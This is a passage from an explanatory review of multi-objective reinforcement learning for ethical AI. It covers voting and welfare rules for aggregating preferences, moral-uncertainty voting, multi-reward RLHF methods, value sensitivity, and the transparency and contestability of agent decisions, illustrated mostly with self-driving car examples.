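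Korecki and colleagues simulated six levels of traffic 100 times each. Half of the drivers preferred each objective, though the mix at the junction varied from moment to moment. Both kinds of voting avoided the endless red light and did fairly well on stops and waiting. Proportional voting beat majority voting at four of the six levels. Korecki and colleagues also tried combining the two measures into a single reward by adding or multiplying them. In light traffic, the product did better than voting, but in heavy traffic, each combined reward did poorly on one measure while proportional voting did well on both.

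Because the drivers were evenly split, the experiment shows little about how a permanent minority would fare. Proportional voting also depends more than it seems to on the units of the rewards. The method uses a softmax function to turn each network's raw estimates into scores between 0 and 1, which makes the scores more extreme when the estimates are further apart. If the designer multiplied the rewards for stops by ten and no driver changed their vote, the scores for stops in the example would change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.88 and 0.12, while the scores for lights would stay the same.

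Only drivers can vote, so pedestrians waiting to cross have no influence. Drivers can also choose only among the objectives they are given. Korecki and colleagues say people should ideally select those objectives democratically as well.

### What aggregation rules do to minorities

A vote for an objective shows only which one a person prefers. If the system also knows how good each policy is for each person, it can use a social welfare function, which combines everyone's utilities into one number. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in an overview of MORL as a tool for pluralistic alignment, explain that this fits multi-objective learning directly, because each person corresponds to one component of the reward vector and the welfare function is the utility function.

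Suppose three neighbours share a self-driving minibus. Two live on the main road and the third lives up a hill. The bus can go straight to town, make a short detour that leaves the third neighbour some way to walk, or drive to their door.

| Rule | Direct (10, 10, 1) | Short detour (8, 8, 3) | Long detour (5, 5, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 0 votes | 1 vote | Direct |
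| Sum of utilities | 21 | 19 | 14 | Direct |
| Generalised Gini | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 | Short detour |
| Nash welfare | 4.6 | 5.8 | 4.6 | Short detour |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 4 | Long detour |

The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight (here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1). Nash welfare multiplies the utilities together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of people (here three).

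Under majority voting, the third neighbour loses every day, however much the direct route harms them. The sum reflects the size of the harm, but a majority's small gains can still outweigh it. The minimum protects the third neighbour most, but choosing the long detour over the short one gives them only 1 more point and the other two 3 fewer points each. Supporters of the minimum often appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) applies his ethics to agents that learn norms.

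The rules also respond differently to people who misreport their utilities. If the third neighbour multiplied all their figures by ten, the sum would switch to the long detour. Nash welfare would still select the same policy, because the product for every policy would grow by the same factor. Under the minimum, people can gain by understating their utilities. If one of the neighbours on the main road divided their figures by 20, the bus would go straight to town.

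Vamplew, Foale and colleagues point out that people can disagree about values as well as results. A system could therefore have a reward component for each value, a utility function for each person and a welfare function that combines those utilities. They knew of no MORL agent that did all this. Using one reward component per person instead would soon make the reward vector too long, since most MORL algorithms are efficient only with about two to four objectives.

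Grouping people into clusters would shorten the vector, but the designer would have to decide how much each cluster counts. If the system maximises the lowest cluster's utility, a cluster of ten people gets as much protection as a cluster of ten thousand. If clusters count by size, small ones can lose every time. None of these rules depends on whether a group's wishes are decent. Maximising the lowest utility protects a group that wants to get rid of cyclists as much as a group that wants a safe way to school.

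### An agent unsure which ethical theory is right

Ethical theories can disagree too, even when an agent serves only one person. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives the agent a credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. The designer might set them by surveying the people affected. Each theory scores actions and their immediate outcomes by how choiceworthy they are.

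The simplest approach is to reward the agent with the average score:

reward = Σ (credence × choiceworthiness)

This works only if the theories use a common scale, and utilitarianism and deontology may not share one. Suppose a car taking an injured passenger to hospital assigns a credence of 0.6 to a utilitarian theory and 0.4 to a rule-based one, which happens to use larger numbers.

| Option | Utilitarian | Rule-based | Average score | Variance voting |
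|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed all the way | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed only on an empty main road | 8 | 80 | 36.8 | 0.46 |
| Keep to the limit | 0 | 100 | 40 | −0.46 |

The average favours keeping to the limit only because the rule-based theory's numbers are larger. Ecoffet and Lehman instead treat the theories as voters and want each to have proportional say, meaning that its influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its numbers.

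An ideal voting system would not let a single theory always determine the result, would never choose an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative, and would not change its choice between two options because a third became available. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic system can meet all three conditions when there are at least three options.

Nash voting is one of two systems that Ecoffet and Lehman propose. Each theory gets the same budget for an episode and uses it to vote for or against actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. This can help a minority theory, because it can save its votes for the decisions that matter most under that theory. If the utilitarian theory splits its budget evenly between two decisions, its votes count for 0.3 in each, and the rule-based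 theory can win one of them by using its whole budget there, which counts for 0.4.

But the theories vote tactically. The utilitarian theory gains most by putting all its votes on speeding all the way, even though it ranks this just slightly above speeding only on the empty road. A compromise that is no theory's first choice can therefore never win. A theory also gets no extra influence in episodes where more is at stake by its standards.

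Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from the scores:

vote = Σ credence × (score − average score) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation are calculated from each theory's scores across the available actions. In a longer task, the scores are expected returns, and the variance is averaged over the situations the agent meets. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale between the theories, so the car in the example picks the compromise.

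The weakness of variance voting is that irrelevant options can change the result. Suppose the car could also refuse to drive at all, which scores −100 under the utilitarian theory and 50 under the rule-based theory. This option ranks first under neither theory and comes last in the vote. But adding it increases the variance of the utilitarian scores, so normalizing them shrinks the differences between the other options. The votes become 0.61 for speeding on the empty road and 0.72 for keeping to the limit, so the car keeps to the limit.

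Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on small grids based on trolley problems and concluded that moral uncertainty can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following one theory alone. The experiments illustrate the method but can't determine how much credence each theory deserves. A survey finding that 60% of people are utilitarians would be a reason to give utilitarianism 60% of the weight if the aim is to treat people fairly, but it would be much weaker evidence that the theory is 60% likely to be true.

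### Language models with several rewards

Companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. Some raters may want short answers and others detailed ones, but a single reward model learns something like their average preference.

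The first methods for several rewards date from 2023 and 2024. Ramé and colleagues' "rewarded soups" start with one pre-trained model and train a separate copy for each reward, for instance one to be helpful and one to be harmless. When a user chooses preference weights, the method mixes the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine how the network behaves:

mixed parameters = w₁ × parameters of copy 1 + w₂ × parameters of copy 2

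The mixture needs no further training, so a few copies can cover many trade-offs. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues see it as a way to handle more objectives than most MORL algorithms can.

However, mixing two models' parameters does not always mix their behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies two parameters together outputs 4 if they are 2 and 2, and also if they are −2 and −2. Averaging these two copies gives parameters of 0 and 0, which output 0. Copies that start from the same model and stay close to it are less likely to have this problem. Parameters of 2 and 2 mix well with 2.2 and 1.8, for example. The method therefore becomes less reliable as training moves the copies apart.

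Rewards-in-Context, by Yang and colleagues, trains a single model on examples whose prompts include their scores for, say, helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. A user can then put the scores they want in the prompt. But they may ask for a combination that no training example had, and the requested scores may not affect the answer, as sometimes happens with agents that take preference weights as input.

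MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, groups raters by their preferences, learns a reward for each group and trains one model to maximise the lowest group's reward. Suppose that 90% of users rate terse answers 9 and fuller ones 6, while the other 10% rate them 2 and 5. Terse answers have the higher average rating, 8.3 to 5.9, but the maximin rule selects fuller ones because their lowest group rating is 5 rather than 2. The minority then gets usable answers, but most users get worse ones. If the model could recognise which group a user belonged to, it could give each group the style it prefers.

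More recently, *Projection Optimization* (2025) presented a general framework for RLHF that handles several objectives and several groups together. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) connects such research to Blackwell's 1956 theorem about games whose payoffs are vectors. A player in such a game might want an average of at least 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. The theorem gives the conditions under which the player can get the average as close to such a target as they like, whatever the opponent does. The distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many rounds.

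Paxton explains why this guarantee doesn't apply to real language models. The theorem requires a convex target, meaning a mixture of two acceptable outcomes must also be acceptable, but trade-offs between rewards often lack this property. The player must also find the exact best response in every round, whereas language model training adjusts a huge neural network step by step, using imperfect learned estimates, and may settle on a poor policy. Commercial RLHF systems also don't use this algorithm.

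Even if the conditions held, the theorem would apply only to averages. A chatbot could meet an average safety target of 0.8 by giving perfect answers to four people and a disastrous one to a fifth person.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that averages hide this sort of failure in today's models. They wrote 91 prompts in which objectives conflict, people with a legitimate interest disagree, or important information is missing. They judged whether each answer dealt with the problem properly, for example by setting out the different positions or asking a question. Of the 364 answers from four models, 13.7% did so, or 27.2% including partial successes. Some answers looked cautious and reasonable but presented the mainstream view as if nobody disagreed.

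Bao and colleagues call this a pilot and don't claim that it represents ordinary use. They designed the prompts to expose these failures, so the low percentages are weak evidence of how often the failures happen. The results do show that a model can give answers that look acceptable and still fail to represent a disagreement.

### Is it enough to let the user set the weights?

Some choices about a chatbot, such as how long or funny its answers are, affect almost nobody but the user. Letting each user set the weights is the right solution for these choices, because an average over all users may suit none of them. It also lets people with unusual tastes get what they want without needing a majority to agree.

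The same controls can cause harm when an answer affects someone other than the user. With a rewarded soup, a user who sets the weight on harmlessness to zero gets the copy trained only to be helpful. That model matches the user's preferences exactly, but it may help them write a threatening letter to a neighbour. A minimum weight on harmlessness would reduce this risk, but someone other than the user should set it.

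Even a sensible minimum can't settle every case. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a security expert asks for code that looks for weaknesses in a computer system. An attacker could make the same request with the same weights. The weights measure how much each of them wants the code, but not whether the system's owner has agreed to the search, so the model would have to ask about that.

Bao and colleagues conclude that MORL preserves trade-offs but not legitimacy. A reward vector can show how much privacy a model trades for speed, but not whether the person choosing that trade-off has any right to make it. They propose applying limits on safety, legality and privacy before any optimisation, and letting people with a legitimate interest take part in decisions where disagreement remains. They count groups as legitimate stakeholders if a decision materially affects their welfare or rights,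 for example. Some of the difficulty then lies in deciding who qualifies, though in many cases that is easier than agreeing on the weights.

In another of their examples, a hospital's compliance officer wants a quick briefing for the board about a spreadsheet that a contractor may have leaked. The officer would turn up the weight on speed. The patients whose records might be in the spreadsheet would probably care more about privacy, but they can't set the weights because they aren't users of the model.

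## Noticing which values are at stake

The patients' privacy is safe only if someone or something notices that it is at risk. Value sensitivity is an agent's ability to notice that a value is at stake. Deschamps and colleagues do not include it among the four features they propose for an ethical MORL agent. An agent without value sensitivity can follow its user's weights and all of its norms and still do harm that neither the weights nor the norms cover.

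In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen place machines along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to values. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but little sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on ethical questions may be the reverse, since it takes patients' interests into account but does nothing on its own. Autonomy can also increase without any increase in sensitivity. If a manufacturer lets its self-driving car drive in the old town as well as on the motorway, the car will meet more cyclists and school groups but be no better at registering what matters to them.

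The similar phrase "value-sensitive design" refers to a practice for human designers, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards. Designers first find out the values of everyone the product will affect, including people who will never use it, and then check which technical choices support those values. For the car, they would talk to cyclists as well as passengers. The finished car might have no value sensitivity itself and still treat cyclists well, because its designers noticed the problem in advance.

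### A considerate action that looks like waste

Suppose a car with rewards for speed, cost saving and comfort catches up with a cyclist. Passing half a metre away gives a reward vector of (3, 0.2, 1), while slowing down and leaving more room gives (2.5, 0.1, 1). Passing close is at least as good on every objective, so no choice of weights gives leaving room a higher score. If these were the values of two driving policies, an algorithm that computes the Pareto front would discard the considerate one before the passenger could choose it.

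Adding a fourth component for the cyclist's fright, with −2 for passing close and 0 for leaving room, means that neither option dominates the other any longer. With equal weights, leaving room scores 0.9 and passing close scores 0.55.

An agent may serve a value by accident even if none of its objectives represents that value. Deschamps and colleagues give environmental impact as a concern that the car's three objectives could fail to address. Fuel costs money, so a car that saves money will usually emit less. But if the passenger switches to a fixed monthly price, using more fuel no longer lowers the reward for cost saving, so emissions can rise without any change in the rewards.

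### When the component is there

The car can have a component for fright but lack information about what makes a cyclist frightened. Suppose its sensors detect cyclists but not whether they are wobbling. Passing close adds 2 points of utility for the passenger. The fright subtracts 0.5 points if the cyclist is steady and 10 if the cyclist is wobbling. One in ten cyclists is wobbling, so the fright subtracts an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 points. This is less than 2, so the car passes everyone closely. If the state recorded wobbling, a car with the same weights would stay behind the wobbling cyclists and pass the others closely.

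Accurate rewards don't solve this. A simulator can track which cyclists wobble and penalise the car correctly during training, but the policy can depend only on what the car observes. The designer has to add the missing information to the state, which can have drawbacks. *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, another chapter of Chaput's thesis, treats the choice of a system's inputs as an ethical choice, especially where it affects privacy or accuracy. A camera that estimates cyclists' ages could help protect children, but it would also film everyone who rides past.

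Even with the right components and facts, the agent may not recognise that two values conflict. Suppose an ambulance approaches from behind, and the car can make room only by pulling into the cycle lane, close to a cyclist. A weighted sum produces an answer as it would for any other decision, and doesn't mark this one as something a person might want to see, even if the two options' totals are 0.90 and 0.89. Chaput and colleagues' dilemma detection would help, but only with values that already have a component and a minimum level.

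A value can also be at stake when nothing conflicts with it. Chaput's chapter argues that trolley problems, which philosophers devised to bring out the difference between killing and letting die, are not realistic tests for learning agents. It recommends testing easy cases too. In a simulated electricity grid, for example, an agent should probably not take more energy than it needs, even when there is plenty, so that others can also use some. The right action is easy to identify, but an agent can still fail to recognize that a value is at stake.

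### Asking the people affected

The obvious way to find missing values is to ask people. Chaput's chapter uses the term "ethical injection" for the data and design choices that steer a system towards an ethical outcome. It argues that AI experts should make these choices with philosophers, specialists in the application, stakeholders and affected citizens, partly to avoid missing a value.

These people need common ground, which is hard to reach. Cultures define justice differently, so engineers can't simply pick a definition. But a definition that non-engineers agree on may be too abstract to program. The designers also have to simplify the system enough for everyone to discuss it. If they say the computation happens "in the cloud", for instance, participants may forget that physical machines use energy and space. Nobody would then raise the environmental impact, and the consultation would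 miss a value it was supposed to find.

Chaput acknowledges that his project consulted neither users nor stakeholders, so it can't show whether asking them would have revealed values the researchers had missed. Consultation is still worthwhile, because cyclists know things about being overtaken that engineers may not. But people mostly describe problems they have already experienced. A cyclist can talk about inconsiderate human drivers, but may not foresee what it is like when every car in the city has learned the same passing distance. Designers will therefore discover some values only after the cars are on the road.

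### Adding an objective after training

Deschamps and colleagues note that Hayes and colleagues list identifying and adding new objectives among the main areas for future work in MORL. In 2024, Deschamps and colleagues knew of no study of reward vectors whose length can change. They suggest a naive workaround that combines all the rewards into one weighted total and uses a learning method that copes with changing rewards. But the agent then no longer learns a separate estimate for each value.

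*Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more complete method. The agent's network has a shared part and a separate output for each objective. When a new objective arrives, the network gets another output and reuses what the shared part has learned.

The agent must also not forget its old objectives, even if it no longer receives rewards for them. In one of their examples, the sensors behind the reward for staying in the middle lane fail, but some passengers still want the car to stay there. Li and colleagues train a second network to predict each reward. When a real reward disappears, the agent keeps practising with the predicted one. If the predictions are never wrong by more than δ on any objective, training on them loses the user at most

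2δ / (1 − γ)

With an error of 0.1, the loss is at most 2 if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and at most 20 if γ is 0.99. An agent that looks further ahead therefore needs more accurate predictions for the same guarantee.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks and report that it beat the best alternative by 171%. They compared methods by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that an agent's policies dominate. The gain varied widely between benchmarks. In a fruit tree environment, the method scored 1.06 and the best alternative 1.04, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A larger hypervolume also doesn't necessarily mean a better result for a particular user.

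Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, avoid retraining. Each objective has its own policy, and every few steps the policies bid for the right to choose the next actions. Each policy incurs a penalty in proportion to its bid, so a high bid is worthwhile only if control makes a big difference to its objective.

Shabadi and Mallik give the example of a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Suppose the policy for a cat that is about to wander off has an expected return of 10 if it controls the robot now and 2 if it doesn't, so it gains 8 from control. The policy for a sleeping cat has expected returns of 10 and 9, so it gains only 1. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the most to gain wins the auction. When another cat wants food, the system adds a copy of the same policy, and the robot can respond at once.

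In a grid version of the shelter and two Atari games, this worked much better than training a single policy for all the objectives. But the objectives must all be the same kind, such as reaching a place. A car built this way could immediately accept another passenger's destination, but it couldn't start taking care not to frighten cyclists, because it would have no trained policy to copy.

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) addresses the case, probably common in industry, where people ask for other objectives only after engineers have trained a good policy for the main task. Its method takes policies that each specialise in one objective and uses their training data to build compromises between them. A car manufacturer could keep its existing policy, train a specialist in giving cyclists room, and extract a range of policies between the two, though someone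 would still have to write the specialist's reward.

All this work starts after a person has noticed the missing value and found a grounding for it. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, adaptation to a growing set of objectives has so far relied on linear weights supplied from outside the agent and on signals that mark a change of task. Non-linear trade-offs remain untested in this setting. An agent could prepare for new objectives by marking situations that look very different from the rest, so that it learns faster if a user later attaches an objective to one of them. But it may mark a burning lorry and an oddly painted bus shelter as equally unusual, even though only the lorry is likely to put a value at stake.

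### Leaving unfamiliar cases to a person

A car that can detect unfamiliar situations could ask a person what to do. This seems sensible for a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic by hand, because the car only needs to detect that its training didn't cover the case, not identify which values are involved.

A familiar situation can still be morally important, though. The car may have passed cyclists too closely on the same street a thousand times, so nothing about the next one looks new. If the state omits wobbling, the car can't distinguish a wobbling cyclist from a steady one. Asking for help works best for problems the car can already detect.

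Asking also takes time. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 70 metres in the five seconds a passenger might need to look up, understand the question and answer. The car could slow down while it waits, if that is safe. Even then, the passenger may be the wrong person to ask, because the cyclist bears the consequences. Trained remote operators would be less partial, but the company would have to employ enough of them.

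### Using language models to spot values

A language model could look for values missing from the reward vector. Its response to a description of the close pass may well mention that the cyclist could be frightened, even if the car's designers never thought of this, because people have written a lot about being overtaken and the model has learned from it.

The available measurements are only indirect evidence of how well this would work. One worry is false alarms. Only one in nine of the actions that Mujtaba and colleagues' text classifiers flagged as killing were flagged correctly. At that rate, a car that consulted its passenger at every flag would ask eight needless questions for each useful one, and passengers would soon stop reading them.

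In the pilot by Bao and colleagues, language models rarely dealt properly with conflicts and disagreements. Because the pilot graded the answers, it is hard to tell whether a model missed the conflict or recognised it and went ahead anyway. If models usually recognise the conflict, designers may get much better results by having them list the people affected before they answer.

A language model is also limited by its input. If the description reads "cyclist ahead" and omits the wobbling, the model is no better able than the car to notice what is at stake. Images from the car's cameras would help, but with the same loss of privacy as before.

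For now, language models seem more useful between drives than during them. A model could go through recordings and suggest which values were at stake, and people could then decide which of those values deserve a component. A false alarm would take a minute of a reviewer's time instead of interrupting a journey. The suggestions would add to what the designers learn from cyclists, who may object to things that the model doesn't flag and the reviewers don't find troubling.

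### Would a longer reward vector be enough?

A supporter of MORL could reply that the car needs only a more complete reward vector, not a special ability to notice values. If designers add components for fright, emissions, noise and whatever else people care about, the usual methods can handle the trade-offs.

This is a good answer when the only problem is a missing component, as the close pass example shows. It doesn't help the car that can't detect the wobbling, and more components create more conflicts that the agent may not recognise. They also make the user's task harder, because four objectives have six pairs to trade off and sixteen have 120.

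Long reward vectors are also difficult to learn from. In *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Sung (2025) therefore compress the vector into fewer components while the agent learns, in a way that preserves Pareto-optimality. Their method clearly outperformed earlier methods of this type, including in an environment with sixteen objectives.

However, compression could hide conflicts that value sensitivity is supposed to reveal. The passenger's discomfort and the cyclist's fright may usually occur together, since harsh driving causes both. Merging them would save space but would make the most important case here harder to recognize. In that case, the car passes close to the cyclist, and the ride is smooth for the passenger but terrifying for the cyclist.

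The 2026 thesis by Deschamps reports progress without this kind of merging, for users who care about every single outcome. According to its summary, compact representations that grow with the square of the number of objectives often match or improve on existing methods, some of which need representations that grow exponentially. Going from four objectives to sixteen makes a representation 16 times as large if it grows quadratically, but 4,096 times as large if it doubles with each new objective. A vector with sixteen values may therefore soon be practical, but someone still has to identify which values to include.

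One broad component might cover values that nobody has listed. Deschamps and colleagues describe a method for agents that carry out their main task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. It has given strong results, though so far only in problems with discrete states and actions. A car trained this way might avoid knocking over bins or damaging fences even if nobody had listed either. But a frightened cyclist usually rides on and the street looks the same as before, so the car would register no disturbance unless its designers had already decided to measure fear.

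## Letting people see and challenge what the agent does

Designers can learn about a value they missed from complaints, such as one from a frightened cyclist. But the cyclist first has to find out what the car did and why, and then someone has to be able to change how it behaves. Transparency is the user's ability to find out what the agent does, why, and which trade-offs it makes. Contestability is the ability of the user, or anyone else the agent affects, to challenge a decision and have it reviewed or changed. The four features that Deschamps and colleagues propose include neither transparency nor contestability.

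### What a reward vector reveals

Suppose the passenger with a bad back asks why the car braked at the speed bump. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, point out that an agent with a single reward could only report that braking had the higher expected reward. An agent with a reward vector could report what it expected for each objective and show that braking was the best compromise under the user's utility function. If the weights are linear, it can also show how much each objective contributed to the advantage of braking.

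| Objective | Braking minus accelerating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −5.4 | 0.1 | −0.54 |
| Cost saving | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Comfort | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.24 |
| Total | | | 1.00 |

The car can report to the passenger that it braked mainly for comfort, despite the loss of speed, and that it would have accelerated if the weight on speed had been above about 0.24. The passenger then knows which setting to change.

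This breakdown doesn't work for non-linear utility functions. For example, if the delivery truck maximises the lower of its two delivery counts, its explanation has to include the running totals. Otherwise, the truck will seem to favour whichever client is behind.

Even a correct breakdown may mean little to a passenger who doesn't know what a comfort score of 2.1 stands for. Mannion and colleagues note that a designer could penalise hitting a piece of street furniture by 10, 100 or 1,000,000 points without much justification for any of them. They suggest giving a reward of 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and using the utility function to represent how bad the event is. The car could then report, for example, a 0.2% chance of hitting a bollard, and people could dispute that probability separately from how much a collision matters. This is harder for comfort, because someone has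 to decide how hard a jolt must be to count as an event.

A vector also doesn't show what in the camera image led a neural network to predict a comfort score of 2.1. The prediction may be based on the bump or on a shadow that looked like one. In some agents, one network picks the actions and another estimates the returns, so the estimates may be consistent with an action without explaining why the first network picked it. If the designer added up the rewards before training, the agent has no separate estimates, although engineers can recover them by running the policy and recording each reward.

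The vector also doesn't show where its scores came from. A score of −2 for frightening a cyclist could be based on interviews with cyclists or on an engineer's guess. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues therefore want transparency to cover the data, the design process and the people involved as well as the algorithm. They also warn that inspecting an algorithm doesn't remove bias from the data it learned from.

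### Who needs to know what

The passenger may want a one-sentence answer, while an accident investigator needs the sensor data. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, therefore sets separate levels for groups such as users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Level 0 means no transparency. The other levels for users are roughly as follows.

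| Level | What the user gets | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents that explain how the system works, with examples | A manual that explains the weights |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator for trying out different weights |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system just did | "Braked for comfort" |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation | How it would take the same bump with the late-for-the-train weights |
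| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user | A commentary that says more to a nervous passenger |

MORL helps most with levels 3 and 4, because the car can recalculate its choice with different weights. But the levels describe only the kind of explanation the car offers, so passengers may still not understand it. The highest level also isn't always the best, since most passengers would soon switch off constant commentary on minor events.

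Some people don't need explanations. Dignum and colleagues observe that most people don't understand how a combustion engine works but trust the certificates that governments require for vehicles. Certification could likewise reassure cyclists that self-driving cars generally keep their distance, but it would not help a cyclist who wants to know why a particular car didn't.

### Explaining a choice by its alternatives

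*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) reports one of the few tests with users. A simulated robot delivers packages in a building and tries to limit its travel time, its collisions and its intrusion into private areas. It explains its route by comparing it with alternatives. For each objective, it looks for a route that does noticeably better on that objective and as well as possible on the others. It then tells the user, for example, that the alternative would be five minutes shorter but have 0.4 more expected collisions, and that it rejected this route because it did not consider the time saved worth the extra collisions.

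A total intrusiveness score would mean nothing to the user, so the robot instead reports how many places it would pass through without intruding and how many where it would intrude somewhat. This is a sensible way to present any value that has no natural unit, such as how frightened a cyclist is.

Sukkerd and colleagues gave 99 online participants a set of preferences, expressed as a price for each second of travel and each unit of the other two concerns. The participants judged whether the robot's route was the best one available for those preferences, which it was about half the time. All of them saw the route and its expected results, but only 50 also saw the comparisons. The researchers' statistical model gives the following estimates for a typical participant and question.

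| | Correct when the route fitted the preferences | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Without comparisons | 68% | 44% |
| With comparisons | 89% | 75% |

Sukkerd and colleagues say that the comparisons made participants 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but 3.8 is an odds ratio, so the improvement in the table is smaller than that wording suggests, though still large. Most worryingly, people who saw no comparisons and had a robot with the wrong preferences were right less than half of the time, yet their average confidence was about 2.8 out of 4, the same as when the route fitted their preferences. Showing people what an agent plans to do is therefore a poor safeguard if they can't see what else it could have done.

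The comparisons also raised confidence by 0.4 points, although participants who saw them still missed a quarter of the bad routes. The task was fairly artificial. Participants had passed a test in applying the prices and could use a calculator, and the comparisons gave them more routes to price. A passenger who vaguely wants a smooth ride has no prices to apply. The robot also had an exact model of the building, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error often has no such model to calculate the alternatives with.

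### Explaining what an agent has learned

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports that little research explains learned multi-objective policies, and that most of it helps users choose from a set of policies. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews tools for making this choice, such as ways to visualise the solutions and search them for patterns. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) summarises a set of MORL policies by their behaviour as well as their returns. A passenger could then watch how two policies handle the same junction instead of comparing lists of numbers.

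To pick the scenes, they use HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that counts a state as important if the agent expects a much better return from the best action than from the worst. This could leave out scenes that matter to other people. Suppose the car applies the bad-back weights to its three original objectives. The gap between its best and worst actions is 1 at the speed bump but only 0.1 when it overtakes the cyclist, because none of the objectives measures fright. A short summary would show the bump and skip the close pass.

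Other methods describe the objectives or the policy's parameters. In *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation*, Zhan and Cao (2019) have the agent learn how much each objective affects the others and put the result into words. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* links small changes in a policy's parameters to changes in its performance on each objective. This may help engineers adjust a car, but a passenger couldn't use it to find out why the car braked.

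TREX, the method by Rajapakse and colleagues, tries to find out which habits produce a policy's trade-off. It works in four steps.

1. It records the trained agent, with a given set of weights, for 25 episodes and cuts the recordings into segments of 20 steps.
2. It sorts the segments into groups of similar behaviour.
3. It trains one policy to imitate all the recordings, and further policies that each learn from the recordings with one group left out.
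4. It compares the returns. If leaving out a group improves one objective and worsens another, that behaviour probably matters for the trade-off.

One test used a simulated running robot that had to balance speed against saving energy. With equal weights on the two goals, leaving out one group of movements raised the speed return from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy return from 2,129 to 1,813. Videos were more informative than the two returns alone because they showed that this group consisted of small, slow hops, which the robot apparently used to save energy.

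However, TREX explains the imitation, which can differ from the original agent. For a swimming robot with a weight of 0.25 on speed, the original agent's speed return was about 51, and the imitation's was about 18 points higher. Leaving out a group of segments changed the imitation's return by 19 points at most, so the imitation's error was almost as large as the largest effect of leaving out any group. The explanations are also easy to misread. In their discussion, Rajapakse and colleagues themselves reverse the result for the slow hops, describing it as an improvement in energy saving and a loss of speed.

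They did not test TREX with users. Researchers also have no agreed way to evaluate such explanations, and *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rosero, 2025) lists benchmarks as an open problem. One measure is coverage, but it isn't clear whether an explanation of a multi-objective agent should cover the situations the agent meets, its objectives, or both.

### From seeing a decision to changing it

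To get an agent's decision changed, a person needs a way to object and a reviewer who reads the objection and has the authority to act on it. A passenger in a self-driving car may see on a screen that the car gives speed a weight of 0.6 but have no way to object. A cyclist may fill in a complaint form that nobody reads, or a reviewer may agree with the cyclist but have no authority over the car's software.

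*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on contestability and lists the features a contestable system needs. These include explanations, built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The paper also lists practices for the organisation behind the system, such as monitoring it after release, because a complaint is of little use if the organisation can't act on it.

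Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) would have the machine do more. In *Contestable AI Needs Computational Argumentation*, they argue that a contestable system should explain itself step by step in an exchange with people or other machines, assess the grounds for an objection, and revise how it makes decisions if the objection succeeds. They recommend formal argumentation, which AJAR also uses, because it lets a person attack a specific argument. Chaput's judging agents have a similar advantage, since their verdicts come from explicit rules.

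Freedman, Dejl and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025. Their system generates arguments for and against a claim, gives each a strength and calculates a verdict. If a person raises the strength of a supporting argument, the support for the claim can't fall. MORL agents don't always respond so reliably. In the Snake experiment described earlier, raising an objective's weight sometimes made the result worse, so a person who successfully challenged the weights could get more of the behaviour they objected to.

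For the car, contesting a decision requires four things:

- **A record.** The car has to store what its sensors detected, the options it compared, its estimates, the weights, the norms in force and the version of the policy. The version matters because the car may have learned something else by the time anyone asks. Since the record may include video of passers-by, the company should delete it after a while unless someone objects.
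- **A ground for objection.** "I didn't like it" gives a reviewer little to examine. The person needs enough information to say whether the car got a fact wrong, broke a norm or made an unacceptable trade-off.
- **A reviewer.** This person must be able to order a change and shouldn't have an interest in the outcome, as the car's manufacturer would. Dignum and colleagues stress that responsibility stays with people, but it can be spread over developers, manufacturers, owners and authorities. The reviewer has to know which of them can fix the problem.
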